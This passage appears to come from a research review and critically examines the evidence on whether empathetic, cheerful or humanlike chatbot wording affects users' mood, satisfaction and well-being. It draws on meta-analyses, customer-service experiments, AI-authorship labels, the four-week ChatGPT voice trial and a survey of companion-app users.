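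The pooled analysis also left out robots, animated characters and chatbots that only let users choose from menus, so its result does not cover the experiments with Rose, the robot receptionist Olivia or the joking NAO robot. It mostly describes typed conversations with fairly young people, aged about 30 on average. The search ended in December 2023, too early to include much research on chatbots that run on large language models.

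### Comparisons with no chatbot at all

Most other meta-analyses measure whether having a chatbot helps, regardless of how it talks. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 randomised trials in adolescents and young adults. Chatbots reduced negative affect by 0.27 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.53, but had little effect on positive affect. A 2023 review of 32 trials of mental health agents found almost the same reduction in negative affect (g = 0.28). Its estimate for positive affect was 0.19, which could be due to chance. The two reviews cover overlapping periods and may share trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

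The control groups in Feng and colleagues' review had no chatbot. They had their usual care, reading material, a place on a waiting list or just a questionnaire. Any benefit could therefore come from therapy exercises, regular attention or having something to do.

These results also make it harder to interpret 0.49 as an effect on mood. If a whole chatbot programme reduces negative affect by less than 0.3, warmer wording alone is unlikely to do much more. The comparison is rough, since many of the trials lasted weeks while experiments on wording often measure people right after a single chat. The confidence intervals also overlap. But the most likely explanation for the larger figure is that wording affects outcomes such as feeling validated more than it affects mood.

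### Do more empathetic chatbots do better?

Some reviewers have divided trials by how empathetic the chatbots were. In the 2023 review, chatbots that gave empathetic responses reduced depressive symptoms by 0.46 standard deviations, and the others by 0.14. This difference may not be due to empathy, because the trials randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a control group, not to a more or less empathetic chatbot. The empathetic chatbots may also have been newer, better designed or tested on people with more room to improve.

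*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a similar analysis of 11 depression trials. Two reviewers rated each chatbot's emotional responsiveness from 1 to 5, based on its description. The more responsive chatbots reduced symptoms by 0.63 standard deviations and the less responsive ones by 0.42. Judging by the published confidence intervals, this difference of 0.21 could easily be due to chance. People who used the more responsive chatbots were also more likely to complete the trial than people in the control groups, but those who used the less responsive ones were not. This suggests that responsiveness may do more to keep people taking part than to relieve their symptoms.

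The overall result of the 11 trials is uncertain. Chatbots reduced symptoms by an average of 0.46, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10. Huang and colleagues also give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would probably fall. It ran from a reduction of 1.50, a very large benefit, to an increase of 0.58, a moderate harm.

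One trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot contributed a reduction of 3.30. Taken literally, that means a random Woebot user would do better than a random control user 99 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe. The funnel plot was also lopsided. When Huang and colleagues used a standard method to fill in three apparently missing trials, the average reduction shrank from 0.46 to 0.13. This correction is rough, because real differences between trials can also make a funnel plot lopsided. Huang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

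Other reviews from 2026 don't isolate wording either. Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, included 39 trials that compared chatbots with any kind of control condition. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, point out that earlier reviews often mixed different outcomes and control conditions. Adding more trials of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the effect of using a chatbot, but wouldn't show whether its wording changes how users feel.

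Reviews of what people think of an agent have far more data. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found that chatbots came across as more empathetic in 13 of 15 comparisons, though this doesn't show how they affected patients' moods. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) combined 165 studies with 54,917 participants. The sense of dealing with a social being was strongly associated with customer satisfaction and loyalty, but more weakly with psychological well-being. The associations were also weaker in emotionally charged encounters, where designers might most hope that a caring tone would help. These associations don't show that a more sociable agent improves well-being, because people who are already in a good mood may find the agent better company.

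## Why the same words affect people differently

Experiments on health chatbots gave widely varying results. Much of the variation probably comes from differences between the chatbots and between the questionnaires, but users also differ. "I'm so sorry to hear that" may comfort one customer and annoy another who just wants a refund. If so, an average effect near zero could combine a benefit for some people with harm to others.

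### What it takes to show that users differ

Suppose researchers suspect that empathetic wording does more for extraverts than for introverts. They randomly assign people to an empathetic or a plain chatbot, measure everyone's mood afterwards, and fit this equation:

mood = b₀ + b₁ × E + b₂ × X + b₃ × (E × X)

Here E is 1 for the empathetic chatbot and 0 for the plain one, and X is 1 for extraverts and 0 for introverts. The number b₁ is the effect of the wording on introverts, b₂ is how much better extraverts feel than introverts after the plain chatbot, and b₃, called the interaction, is the extra effect of the wording on extraverts. Unless b₃ differs clearly from zero, the experiment gives no good evidence that the wording affects the two groups differently.

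Suppose introverts rate their mood at an average of 4.0 out of 7 after using the plain chatbot and 4.1 after the empathetic one, while extraverts average 4.3 and 4.8. The empathetic wording raises mood by 0.1 for introverts and 0.5 for extraverts, so b₃, the difference between these effects, is 0.4. A researcher who studied only the empathetic chatbot would find extraverts ahead by 0.7 and might attribute the whole gap to empathy, although 0.3 of it also appears with the plain chatbot.

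Another common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one but not in the other. Suppose the effect is 0.50 standard deviations in extraverts and 0.25 in introverts, and each estimate has a standard error (its typical margin of error) of 0.20. Only the effect in extraverts is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance.

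Interactions need large samples because the estimate combines the errors of four averages, each based on only a quarter of the participants. For an interaction, the earlier sample-size formula becomes:

N ≈ 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

where N is the total number of people and δ is the difference between the two groups' effects, in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.37 between two kinds of user takes about 920 people, four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size. If the effects differ by only half as much, it takes almost 3,700.

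Experiments on social agents rarely come close to these numbers, so they miss most real differences and exaggerate the ones they find. Researchers also have many traits to choose from, which makes a false positive more likely. A striking subgroup result from a small sample is therefore quite likely to disappear when someone repeats the experiment.

### Personality

Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots*, gave 39 people a phone chatbot for a week. Five times a day, it asked them to mark their mood on a grid of valence and arousal. One version matched its scripted reply to their mood, usually with emojis. Someone who felt bad and agitated might get "Oh I see. I'm sorry to hear that." The other version always answered neutrally, with replies such as "Thanks for the rating."

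Extraverts who had the emotional version rated its likeability 5.17 out of 7 on average, while introverts rated it 4.43. This comparison covered only 19 people. It also left out the neutral version, which extraverts may have liked better too, so it doesn't test the interaction between extraversion and version. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the result was not quite significant (p = 0.065) when the researchers used full extraversion scores instead of splitting people into two groups. The published test implies a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 1.9.

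The paper doesn't report the chatbot's effect on mood separately for extraverts and introverts. Across all participants, 81 per cent of mood reports were positive with the emotional version and 69 per cent with the neutral one. The published p-value of 0.009 doesn't match the published spread of the scores. On PANAS, which covered the whole week, the change in positive affect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

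The emotional replies may have changed what people reported instead of how they felt. One participant found the responses to bad moods disheartening and became reluctant to report such moods. Others complained that the chatbot reacted as strongly to slight feelings as to intense ones. One found it "kind of weird" to get "Bummer" after reporting an almost neutral mood. The same sentence can therefore suit one user and be excessive for another whose feelings are milder, whatever their personalities.

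### Anger and other starting moods

A humanlike chatbot can be a disadvantage when the user is angry. In one marketing experiment, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. For about half of them, the story added infuriating details, such as waiting on hold and then being passed between representatives. Everyone then used a scripted chatbot that was either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and referred to itself as "I".

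Angry customers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5 and the impersonal version 2.58. The other customers rated Jamie slightly higher than the impersonal version (3.44 against 3.16), a difference that could be due to chance. The interaction between anger and chatbot version was significant (p = 0.02), so this is much better evidence of a difference between users than the result for extraverts. People who imagined a sad version of the story, by contrast, rated the humanlike chatbot higher than the impersonal one (2.53 stars against 1.90).

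The researchers think that a name and a face lead people to expect more, and that angry people punish a chatbot for disappointing them. Two follow-up experiments with angry customers support this. Human features did no detectable harm when the chatbot solved the problem, or when it warned people beforehand that it was just a bot and might not be able to help.

These experiments varied how human the chatbot seemed, not how sympathetic it was. Wording alone had a less certain effect than wording and a face together. When Jamie had no face, angry customers rated the company 4.69 out of 7, which was not significantly below the 5.06 they gave it after the impersonal chatbot. With a face, the rating fell to 4.28. *Emotional artificial intelligence* (Rohden and Espartel, 2026) cites other research in which empathetic chatbots reduced customers' anger after something had gone wrong. So the experiments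 don't show that angry customers want a cold reply, and these customers may well accept an apology from a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be human.

The participants were also imagining their anger, and they rated their satisfaction, not their mood. A smaller piece of evidence does concern feelings. Researchers had people recall a positive or a neutral experience before chatting with a chatbot. Those who recalled a positive experience were more sensitive to the chatbot's empathy, but the neutral group felt more positive during an empathetic conversation, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

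### What customers expect

Even a calm customer may not want a cheerful chatbot. *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) proposes that cheerful wording has two opposing effects. Customers may pick up the cheerful mood, which is called emotional contagion, and think better of the service. But they may also find the wording jarring because they don't expect software to have feelings. These effects can cancel out, and which one is stronger depends on what the customer expected.

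Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) describes three experiments that tested this idea. In one, 155 people asked for help with an item missing from an order. The researchers told some of them that the agent was a person and others that it was a bot. The agent used either neutral wording or cheerful wording, which included words such as "delighted" and "excited" and extra exclamation marks. Cheerful wording improved people's evaluations of the service when they thought the agent was human, but had no effect when they thought it was a bot.

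In another experiment, 88 people imagined returning a textbook through a cheerful or a neutral bot. People who wanted a friendly relationship tended to appreciate the cheerful version, but those who saw the exchange as a transaction had a worse experience with it. A third experiment, with 177 students, supported the explanation that emotion from a machine violates people's expectations.

The textbook experiment illustrates how a benefit and a harm could average out to nothing. However, an experiment with 88 people split evenly into two types can reliably detect an interaction only if the effects on the two types differ by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large difference. Also, participants described what they wanted from a service after the chat, so a pleasant conversation could have made some of them answer more warmly.

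The experiments took place in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. Few customers had talked to a fluent chatbot by then. If the explanation is right, the penalty for cheerfulness should shrink as people get used to machines that sound emotional, so these results may not apply to customers in 2026.

### The task and the time available

Rohden and Espartel got a more favourable result with a similar task. In one of their three experiments, 108 Portuguese consumers imagined using a chatbot to track a package. The plain version wrote "Type the number of your parcel", and the empathetic one added "I hope to help you find your package" before this. Across the three experiments, with 643 participants in total, people found empathetic chatbots warmer and more competent, and were more satisfied with the service.

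This result may be consistent with the finding that cheerful bots don't help. The plain version was rather curt, so some of the benefit may have come from ordinary politeness. The added sentence is also about the customer's problem, whereas "I'm delighted to help" is about the chatbot's supposed feelings, which people may accept less readily from a machine. Rohden and Espartel did not compare the two kinds of sentence.

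In *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Government Chatbot Empathy* (2026), Li, Zhou and Hu tested whether a deadline changes the effect of empathetic language. They had 148 people in China read a conversation about renewing an identity card and imagine themselves as the citizen. In one version, the chatbot used emoticons and phrases such as "I completely understand your situation." In the other, it just gave instructions. Willingness to use such a chatbot again averaged 5.64 out of 7 with the empathetic version and 3.33 with the plain one.

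This effect is about 1.5 standard deviations, far larger than the pooled effect of 0.11 on people's use of health chatbots. The empathetic wording is unlikely to have caused all of it, because the two conversations also differed in what the citizen wrote. In the empathetic version, the citizen mentioned being busy and unsure about the process, which gave the chatbot something to express sympathy about. The chatbot then called the process simple and offered to guide the citizen through it. Participants were also predicting what they would do, while many of the health experiments recorded what people did.

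In a second experiment, 120 people read the same conversations. Half imagined having only five minutes before the service failed, and the other half imagined having to manage their own time to avoid delays. Empathy made people without the five-minute limit feel more engaged (an effect of 0.77) and made the information seem richer to them (0.80). Neither effect was significant among people with the limit.

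In Li and colleagues' first experiment, empathy made people more willing to use a chatbot. In the second, its benefit for engagement and perceived information, which the researchers believe lead to willingness, disappeared, but they report no fall in willingness itself under either kind of time pressure. Their results therefore don't show what they warn of when they call empathy a double-edged sword, that it may reduce willingness to use a chatbot under a deadline.

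Even that is clearer for engagement than for information. Under the deadline, the estimated effect on engagement was −0.11, close to zero. The estimate for information was 0.69, almost as large as without the deadline, but its standard error was 1.00, compared with 0.16 without the deadline, so the true effect could have been negative, zero or much larger. Each group had 30 people, so the difference in standard errors may also be a reporting error. Li and colleagues also conclude that self-imposed time pressure strengthens the effect of empathy, but the experiment had no group without time pressure for comparison.

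Still, the basic idea is sensible. Someone with five minutes left to renew a document probably wants the link first and sympathy later, if at all. A better test would have people use a working chatbot during a real countdown, because people who read a finished conversation don't lose any time to the extra sentences.

### Age and culture

There is much less evidence on age and culture. The experiments with older adults in earlier sections can't be compared directly with those on students, because they used different robots, scripts and tasks. If the residents who talked to Ryan had reacted more warmly than the students who talked to NAO, age would be only one of many possible reasons. A proper test would randomly assign younger and older people to empathetic or plain versions of the same agent.

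In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies that compared agents with human partners who performed equally well. They found no participant characteristic that clearly changed how differently people responded to the two. Because the studies compared agents with people rather than warm wording with plain wording, this result doesn't show that everyone reacts to empathetic wording in the same way. The participants were also 29 years old on average, so the pooled data are a poor guide to how people in their seventies react.

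Researchers may be unable to keep the words the same when they compare cultures. *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) used a Mandarin pun on an idiom about longing to return home. The word for "return" sounds like the word for "turtle", so the idiom can also mean that a turtle's heart is shaped like an arrow. The pun doesn't work in English, so researchers who wanted to compare Chinese and British users would need two different jokes, and any difference in mood could come from the jokes instead of the cultures. Empathetic phrases are easier to translate, but "I understand how you feel" may still sound ordinary in one language and presumptuous in another.

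### When people know that a machine wrote the reply

People can react differently to the same message when a label says that AI wrote it. To study this, researchers have to separate a reply's real author from its apparent author. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies a 2026 review, distinguishes how people perceive replies that AI wrote from how they perceive replies labeled as AI-written.

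*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a comparison of AI and physicians' answers to medical questions from an online forum. Medical professionals who didn't know who had written each answer preferred the AI answer in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases, and also judged the AI answers more empathetic.

In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested how people respond to who wrote a reply and to who they are told wrote it. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives, then received a reply written by AI or a person and labeled as coming from one or the other. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard and understood than replies written by a person, but people gave higher ratings to replies they believed a person had written.

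Later summaries disagree about what happened when the labels were accurate. Rao and colleagues report that people then preferred the human replies. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human. The second account is more specific about which groups it compares, and it makes sense if the AI label made people feel less heard by about as much as the AI's wording made them feel more heard.

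According to Rao and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues also found, in nine studies published in 2025, that people considered replies less empathetic and supportive, and more emotionally negative, when they believed AI had produced them. In an experiment that Wenger and colleagues describe, AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as human-written. The more people suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI for editing, the less empathetic they found the reply.

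In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people judged medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human and AI together. They rated the advice with the human label as more empathetic than the advice with the AI label (d = 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.42). Advice with the joint label scored no better than advice with the AI label.

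The label also lowered ratings of reliability by almost the same amount (d = 0.28), but it didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand. So some of the apparent empathy penalty may come from a more general distrust of medical advice from AI.

### Why AI replies can score higher and still be worth less

These findings fit together if the wording and the label have separate effects:

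AI's lead with honest labels = advantage of its wording − cost of the label

People rate a reply lower when they are told it came from an AI, but they will still rate it above a human reply if its advantage was larger than that drop. The advantage depends on who wrote the human replies, so the AI's lead can easily change from one experiment to the next.

Wenger and colleagues tested this situation with accurate labels. In each round, participants imagined something upsetting, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They chose a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human ones. Participants chose the human deck 57 per cent of the time in a sample of 152 people recruited online, and 58 per cent of the time in a sample of 196 students.

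The online group rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher out of 7. The students rated them 0.83 points higher for empathy and 0.84 points higher for feeling heard, which covered whether the reply made them feel comforted, cared for and validated. Feeling heard is closer to a change in the user's feelings than a rating of the chatbot is, but it isn't a measure of mood.

The human writers were not a strong comparison. Each research assistant had to write 40 replies to imaginary people, and anyone would find it hard to stay sympathetic through that many. In another experiment, with 195 students, Wenger and colleagues used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, some of them from trained crisis responders. The AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points, and the students chose the human deck 62 per cent of the time. Better human writing is the most obvious reason for the smaller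 lead, although the situations also changed, and half of them were now happy.

Someone who wants sympathy may care about more than good wording, which could explain why people keep choosing the replies they like less. A friend's clumsy message after a death shows that the friend thought about you and took the trouble to write, which a machine's polished message doesn't show. This explanation only partly fits the data, because participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had. But effort seemed to count for more when it came from a person. Each extra point of perceived effort went with a 1.09-point increase in feeling heard for human replies, compared with 0.72 for AI replies.

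People also differ in whether they prefer an AI or a person. In the first experiment, a quarter of the participants chose AI more often than not. Shi and colleagues found that people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI, which suggests that these preferences matter. If a company sends every distressed customer to a caring chatbot, many of them will be people who would rather have talked to a person.

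The label may also matter less in a real conversation than on a questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues pooled ratings of qualities such as rapport and empathy, and found that agents scored well below people when participants only imagined the interaction (g = −0.71), but about the same when it happened in real time (g = 0.08). The imagined and real interactions also differed in other ways, but the result is still a reason to be careful with label experiments in which people read a single message.

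The evidence on feelings themselves is less clear. In ten studies of how pleasant people felt while interacting, they felt slightly less pleasant on average with agents than with human partners (g = −0.23), but the confidence interval ran from −0.57 to 0.12, so the true difference could be moderate or zero. *Third-party evaluators* also describes research in which people who talked about their emotions for 25 minutes benefited emotionally whether they believed the listener was a person or an AI. Perhaps the label matters less when the relief comes from talking than when it comes from the reply.

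Most label experiments don't include a plain reply. They can show that people value a caring message less when it is labeled as AI-written, but not that the label weakens the effect of the caring words, since people might value a plain message less by just as much. The missing-item experiment by Han and colleagues did include neutral wording with both labels. Its result suggests that the AI label can remove the benefit of emotional wording, at least for cheerfulness in customer service.

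### Jokes from a machine

Labelling a message as AI-written may hurt jokes less than it hurts expressions of sympathy. Rao and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people who guessed the source of jokes tended to attribute the weak ones to AI. When the researchers disclosed a source, identical jokes got similar ratings whether the label was human or AI. This makes sense if a joke works mainly through surprise, because a pun can be clever whoever wrote it, while "I care about you" is partly a claim about the speaker.

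Rao and colleagues then recorded the brain activity of 57 Mandarin speakers as they read puns and ordinary sentences. Some participants believed an AI companion was sending the messages and others believed a person was, but a program showed both groups the same prepared material. Participants had up to ten seconds to guess each punchline before it appeared, and then rated how funny it was.

On a five-point scale, the puns scored 1.94 points higher than the ordinary sentences when people credited them to AI, and 1.63 points higher when they credited them to a person. The difference between these two increases was not significant (p = 0.088).

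The brain recordings did differ. The researchers measured electrical activity at the scalp in two periods after the punchline appeared:

| Period | What the signal is thought to reflect | Puns from "AI" | Puns from "a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 seconds | Effort to make sense of an unexpected word | −0.26 | −1.31 |
| 1.0 to 1.8 seconds | Later emotional reaction and evaluation | 2.68 | 0.27 |

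The figures are the differences between responses to puns and to ordinary sentences, in millionths of a volt. In the first period, a more negative number means a stronger response. So people seem to have reacted less strongly to the AI's puns at first, and more strongly a moment later. Rao and colleagues suggest that people expected little from an AI, put less effort into working out the pun, and then had to revise their opinion when the pun turned out to be good.

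That explanation is plausible, but the second signal isn't enough to conclude that people enjoyed the AI's jokes more. It was stronger for puns that people found funnier, but novelty and surprise can increase it too. Someone surprised by what the AI can do might produce the same response as someone who is amused. The AI group had also chatted with GPT-4 for three minutes beforehand to make the AI label convincing, so the groups differed in more than the label.

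The statistics also look stronger than they are. The main analysis gives p-values below 0.001, but it uses readings from more than 40 electrodes per person and doesn't fully allow for differences in how individuals react to puns. In the same paper, estimates with much wider margins of error gave p-values of about 0.02 for both periods. This is reasonable evidence of a difference in how people process the jokes, but nobody measured whether their mood improved afterwards.

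## Whether the effect lasts over weeks of use

Most experiments so far have measured how people felt within minutes of a single conversation. Suppose an empathetic chatbot lifts someone's mood by half a point on a seven-point scale, and the lift lasts half an hour. Averaged over a 16-hour day, the lift is less than 0.02 points. Daily chats could add up to more, for example if they gave the user the confidence to ring a friend.

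The benefits of individual chats may not add up over weeks of use. A sympathetic reply from a machine may be a pleasant surprise at first, but probably not by the fortieth time. Someone who reads "that sounds really hard" every evening may stop noticing it, or may come to expect it and feel let down by friends who don't say it. Time with an agent may also replace time with people, especially if the app has features designed to prolong use, so a user could feel better after every chat and still be lonelier at the end of the month.

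### Four weeks of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested this in a trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. American adults agreed to talk to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- an "engaging" voice, with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions when it felt right
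- a "neutral" voice, with instructions to be formal and efficient, and to keep the same tone whatever the user's emotional state
- ordinary ChatGPT in text

They also randomly assigned the type of topic. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own.

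The two voice versions differed only in their added instructions, so comparing them is a direct test of the instruction to be emotional. That instruction changed how the voice sounded as well as what it said, and the neutral version was deliberately distant, not just plain. A language model classified 43 per cent of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29 per cent of the neutral voice's and 47 per cent of those in ordinary text.

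The trial had four main outcomes, all from questionnaires:

- loneliness, with statements such as "I feel left out"
- socialising, based on how many relatives and friends people had been in touch with or could turn to
- emotional dependence, with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot"
- problematic use, such as losing sleep or neglecting tasks because of the chatbot

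None of these measures mood. Participants did rate their emotional state before and after each day's chat, which could have shown whether an initial lift faded over the month. Neither Fang and colleagues nor the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, gives the results.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study, or about 327 for each version. Each of the nine combinations of version and topic ended with at least 99 people, and 109 on average, so there is no sign that far more people dropped out of one version than the others. But people willing to talk to a chatbot every day for a month, for $100, may not react like those who dropped out.

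### The engaging voice against the neutral one

Fang and colleagues compared each voice with text, adjusting for people's earlier scores and the time they spent chatting. They did not test the two voices against each other, but their figures allow an estimate. In the table, a negative number means a lower score at the end of the trial.

| Outcome (scale) | Engaging voice minus text | Neutral voice minus text | Engaging minus neutral (approximate 95 per cent confidence interval) |
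|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.07) |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05) |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |

People who chatted for about five minutes a day with an engaging voice that mirrored their emotions ended up about as lonely, sociable and dependent as those who chatted with a neutral, emotionally distant one. The confidence intervals included only differences smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, the threshold for a small effect.

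People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral one. If longer use is harmful, adjusting for time hides any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking, though an extra 36 seconds a day is unlikely to have done much. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the comparison misses any effect from that week.

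Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice ended up significantly less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those who used text. These results are weaker than they look, because they report 4,896 degrees of freedom when the number should be slightly below the 981 participants. The higher number is consistent with a dataset that includes each person five times, which would make the margins of error less than half as wide as they should be.

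With margins of error recalculated for 981 people, the differences in loneliness could easily be due to chance. The only differences that remain significant are the lower dependence and problematic use with the engaging voice than with text, and one of these could also be due to chance because there were eight comparisons. A second analysis in the same paper, which properly allows for repeated measurements, found no significant difference between text and either voice.

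The effects of topic are just as uncertain. People given personal prompts reportedly ended up slightly lonelier and less dependent than those who chose their own topics, but neither difference holds up in the recalculation.

Across the whole trial, loneliness and socialising both fell by about 0.02 points a week. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these declines don't establish that ChatGPT comforted people or replaced some of their human contact. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

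### People who used the chatbot more

The researchers assigned the versions and topics at random, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. People who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, and reported more problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence, which was 0.11 points higher for each standard deviation increase in daily use. These associations remained statistically significant with wider margins of error.

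These results don't show that long chats harmed anyone. People who had less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). A breakup or an illness during the month could also have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. Time spent chatting accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much people's socialising changed.

Fang and colleagues also report that heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. They suggest that the neutral voice gave people too little support. This is weak evidence for empathetic wording, because the differences are no longer significant after the recalculation, and people who chose to spend a long time talking to a neutral voice may have differed from those who chose to spend a long time typing.

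People who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised and cared about their distress socialised slightly more. The researchers tested more than 40 predictors for each of the four outcomes, so some were bound to look important by chance. They also asked about these perceptions only at the end of the study, when becoming dependent may already have changed how people saw the chatbot.

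*Investigating Affective Use* adds data from outside the trial. OpenAI used software to look for emotional content in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over up to three months. Most rarely or never had emotional conversations, but a small minority showed signs such as seeking support in more than half of their conversations. Among users with at least 14 days of data, these signs mostly stayed level or became less common. They became more common for some people, though, so an average could easily hide a serious problem in a small group.

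### Six weeks with an exercise coach

The coaching trial in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* lasted longer and varied empathy more precisely, but it was far smaller. Every 48 hours, a chatbot on WhatsApp asked people how they had been, whether they had done their planned exercise and how they had felt while doing it. All three versions ran on GPT-4o:

- The least empathetic version had instructions not to express empathy.
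- The standard version had general instructions to be empathetic.
- The most empathetic version looked for remarks that invite empathy, such as "I could have done better", and responded in ways that health professionals typically do.

Each person used a different version of the coach each week and used each version twice, in one of three orders. In a crossover design like this, the effect of one week's version can carry over into the next week.

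People could hardly tell the versions apart. On average, they rated the chatbot's empathy 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0, from the least to the most empathetic version, and the differences were not significant. One participant said in an interview that they "did not really care about it being empathetic" because its job was to get them to exercise.

The claim that empathy helped people even though they didn't notice it is based on changes in their daily steps. Over an average week, daily steps fell by 96 with the least empathetic version, and rose by 82 with the standard version and 99 with the most empathetic one. The margins of error were between 824 and 1,346 steps, at least eight times as large as the changes.

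If these margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, as they are in another of the paper's tables, the measured gap between the most and least empathetic versions was 194 steps, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,800 steps in favour of empathy to 1,400 against it. The study had 13 participants, and the same design would need well over a thousand to reliably detect a true difference of 194 steps.

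Overall step counts didn't rise consistently with empathy either. People averaged 4,741 steps a day with the least empathetic version, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one. These differences weren't significant, and people reported their own steps. Step counts rose during the study whichever version people used. One participant felt "pressured to do something" because the chatbot would ask again, which a chatbot can do without being empathetic.

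Two results reached significance (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047). People's intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so changed more favourably over time with the most empathetic version than with the least empathetic one, by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale. With eight comparisons, at least one of these results could easily be a false positive.

It isn't clear that intention rose, either. The paper reports that it fell by 0.09 points a day with the least empathetic version, which would take the average below the bottom of the scale within six weeks. This is probably a misprint for 0.009. If so, intention fell slightly with the least empathetic version and stayed about the same with the empathetic one. Preventing people from losing interest would still be useful, if a larger trial confirmed the effect.

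Participants rated whether the chatbot had helped them relieve stress, which was the question closest to how they felt. The least empathetic version scored highest (3.7 out of 5) and the most empathetic one lowest (3.2), though this difference could be due to chance. One participant liked the empathetic version when fairly calm but found its questions overwhelming when very stressed. Perhaps reflecting on their feelings is an added task for people who are already struggling.

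Of the 33 people who started, 18 didn't complete the six weeks, and the researchers analysed data from 13, mostly women in their twenties. Half of those who left did so after a conversation with the least empathetic version, a third after the standard version and a sixth after the most empathetic one. If these shares cover all 18, that is nine, six and three people. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so it is only weak evidence that empathy keeps people involved. Several participants complained that the conversations were short and repetitive, which would bore people however empathetic the wording was.

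### Confiding in a companion

People use companion apps very differently from an exercise coach. On Character.AI, for example, users talk to characters that they or others have created, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats.

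Only 12 per cent of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Users sought emotional or social support in 80 per cent of the shared sessions. So asking people why they use a chatbot can greatly underestimate how often they turn to it for comfort.

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, pleasant and unpleasant feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower than other users (0.48, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was wider among those who used the app intensely and among those more willing to tell the chatbot personal things. Among users in general, though, more intense use went with higher well-being.

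The finding about disclosure is surprising because confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being, as Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* points out. One possible reason is that a chatbot can't confide in return. Someone who tells a friend a secret may get one back, which is evidence that the friend trusts them. A chatbot can invent a secret, but most users know it has nothing to lose by sharing it.

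A simpler explanation is that unhappy people have more painful things to talk about. The survey compared different people instead of following the same people as they began to confide in a chatbot, so its results fit either explanation. The headline's suggestion that companions may worsen loneliness goes further than the data. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to want companionship from the app and to confide in it. They also had lower well-being, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using the app for companionship made this link stronger or weaker.

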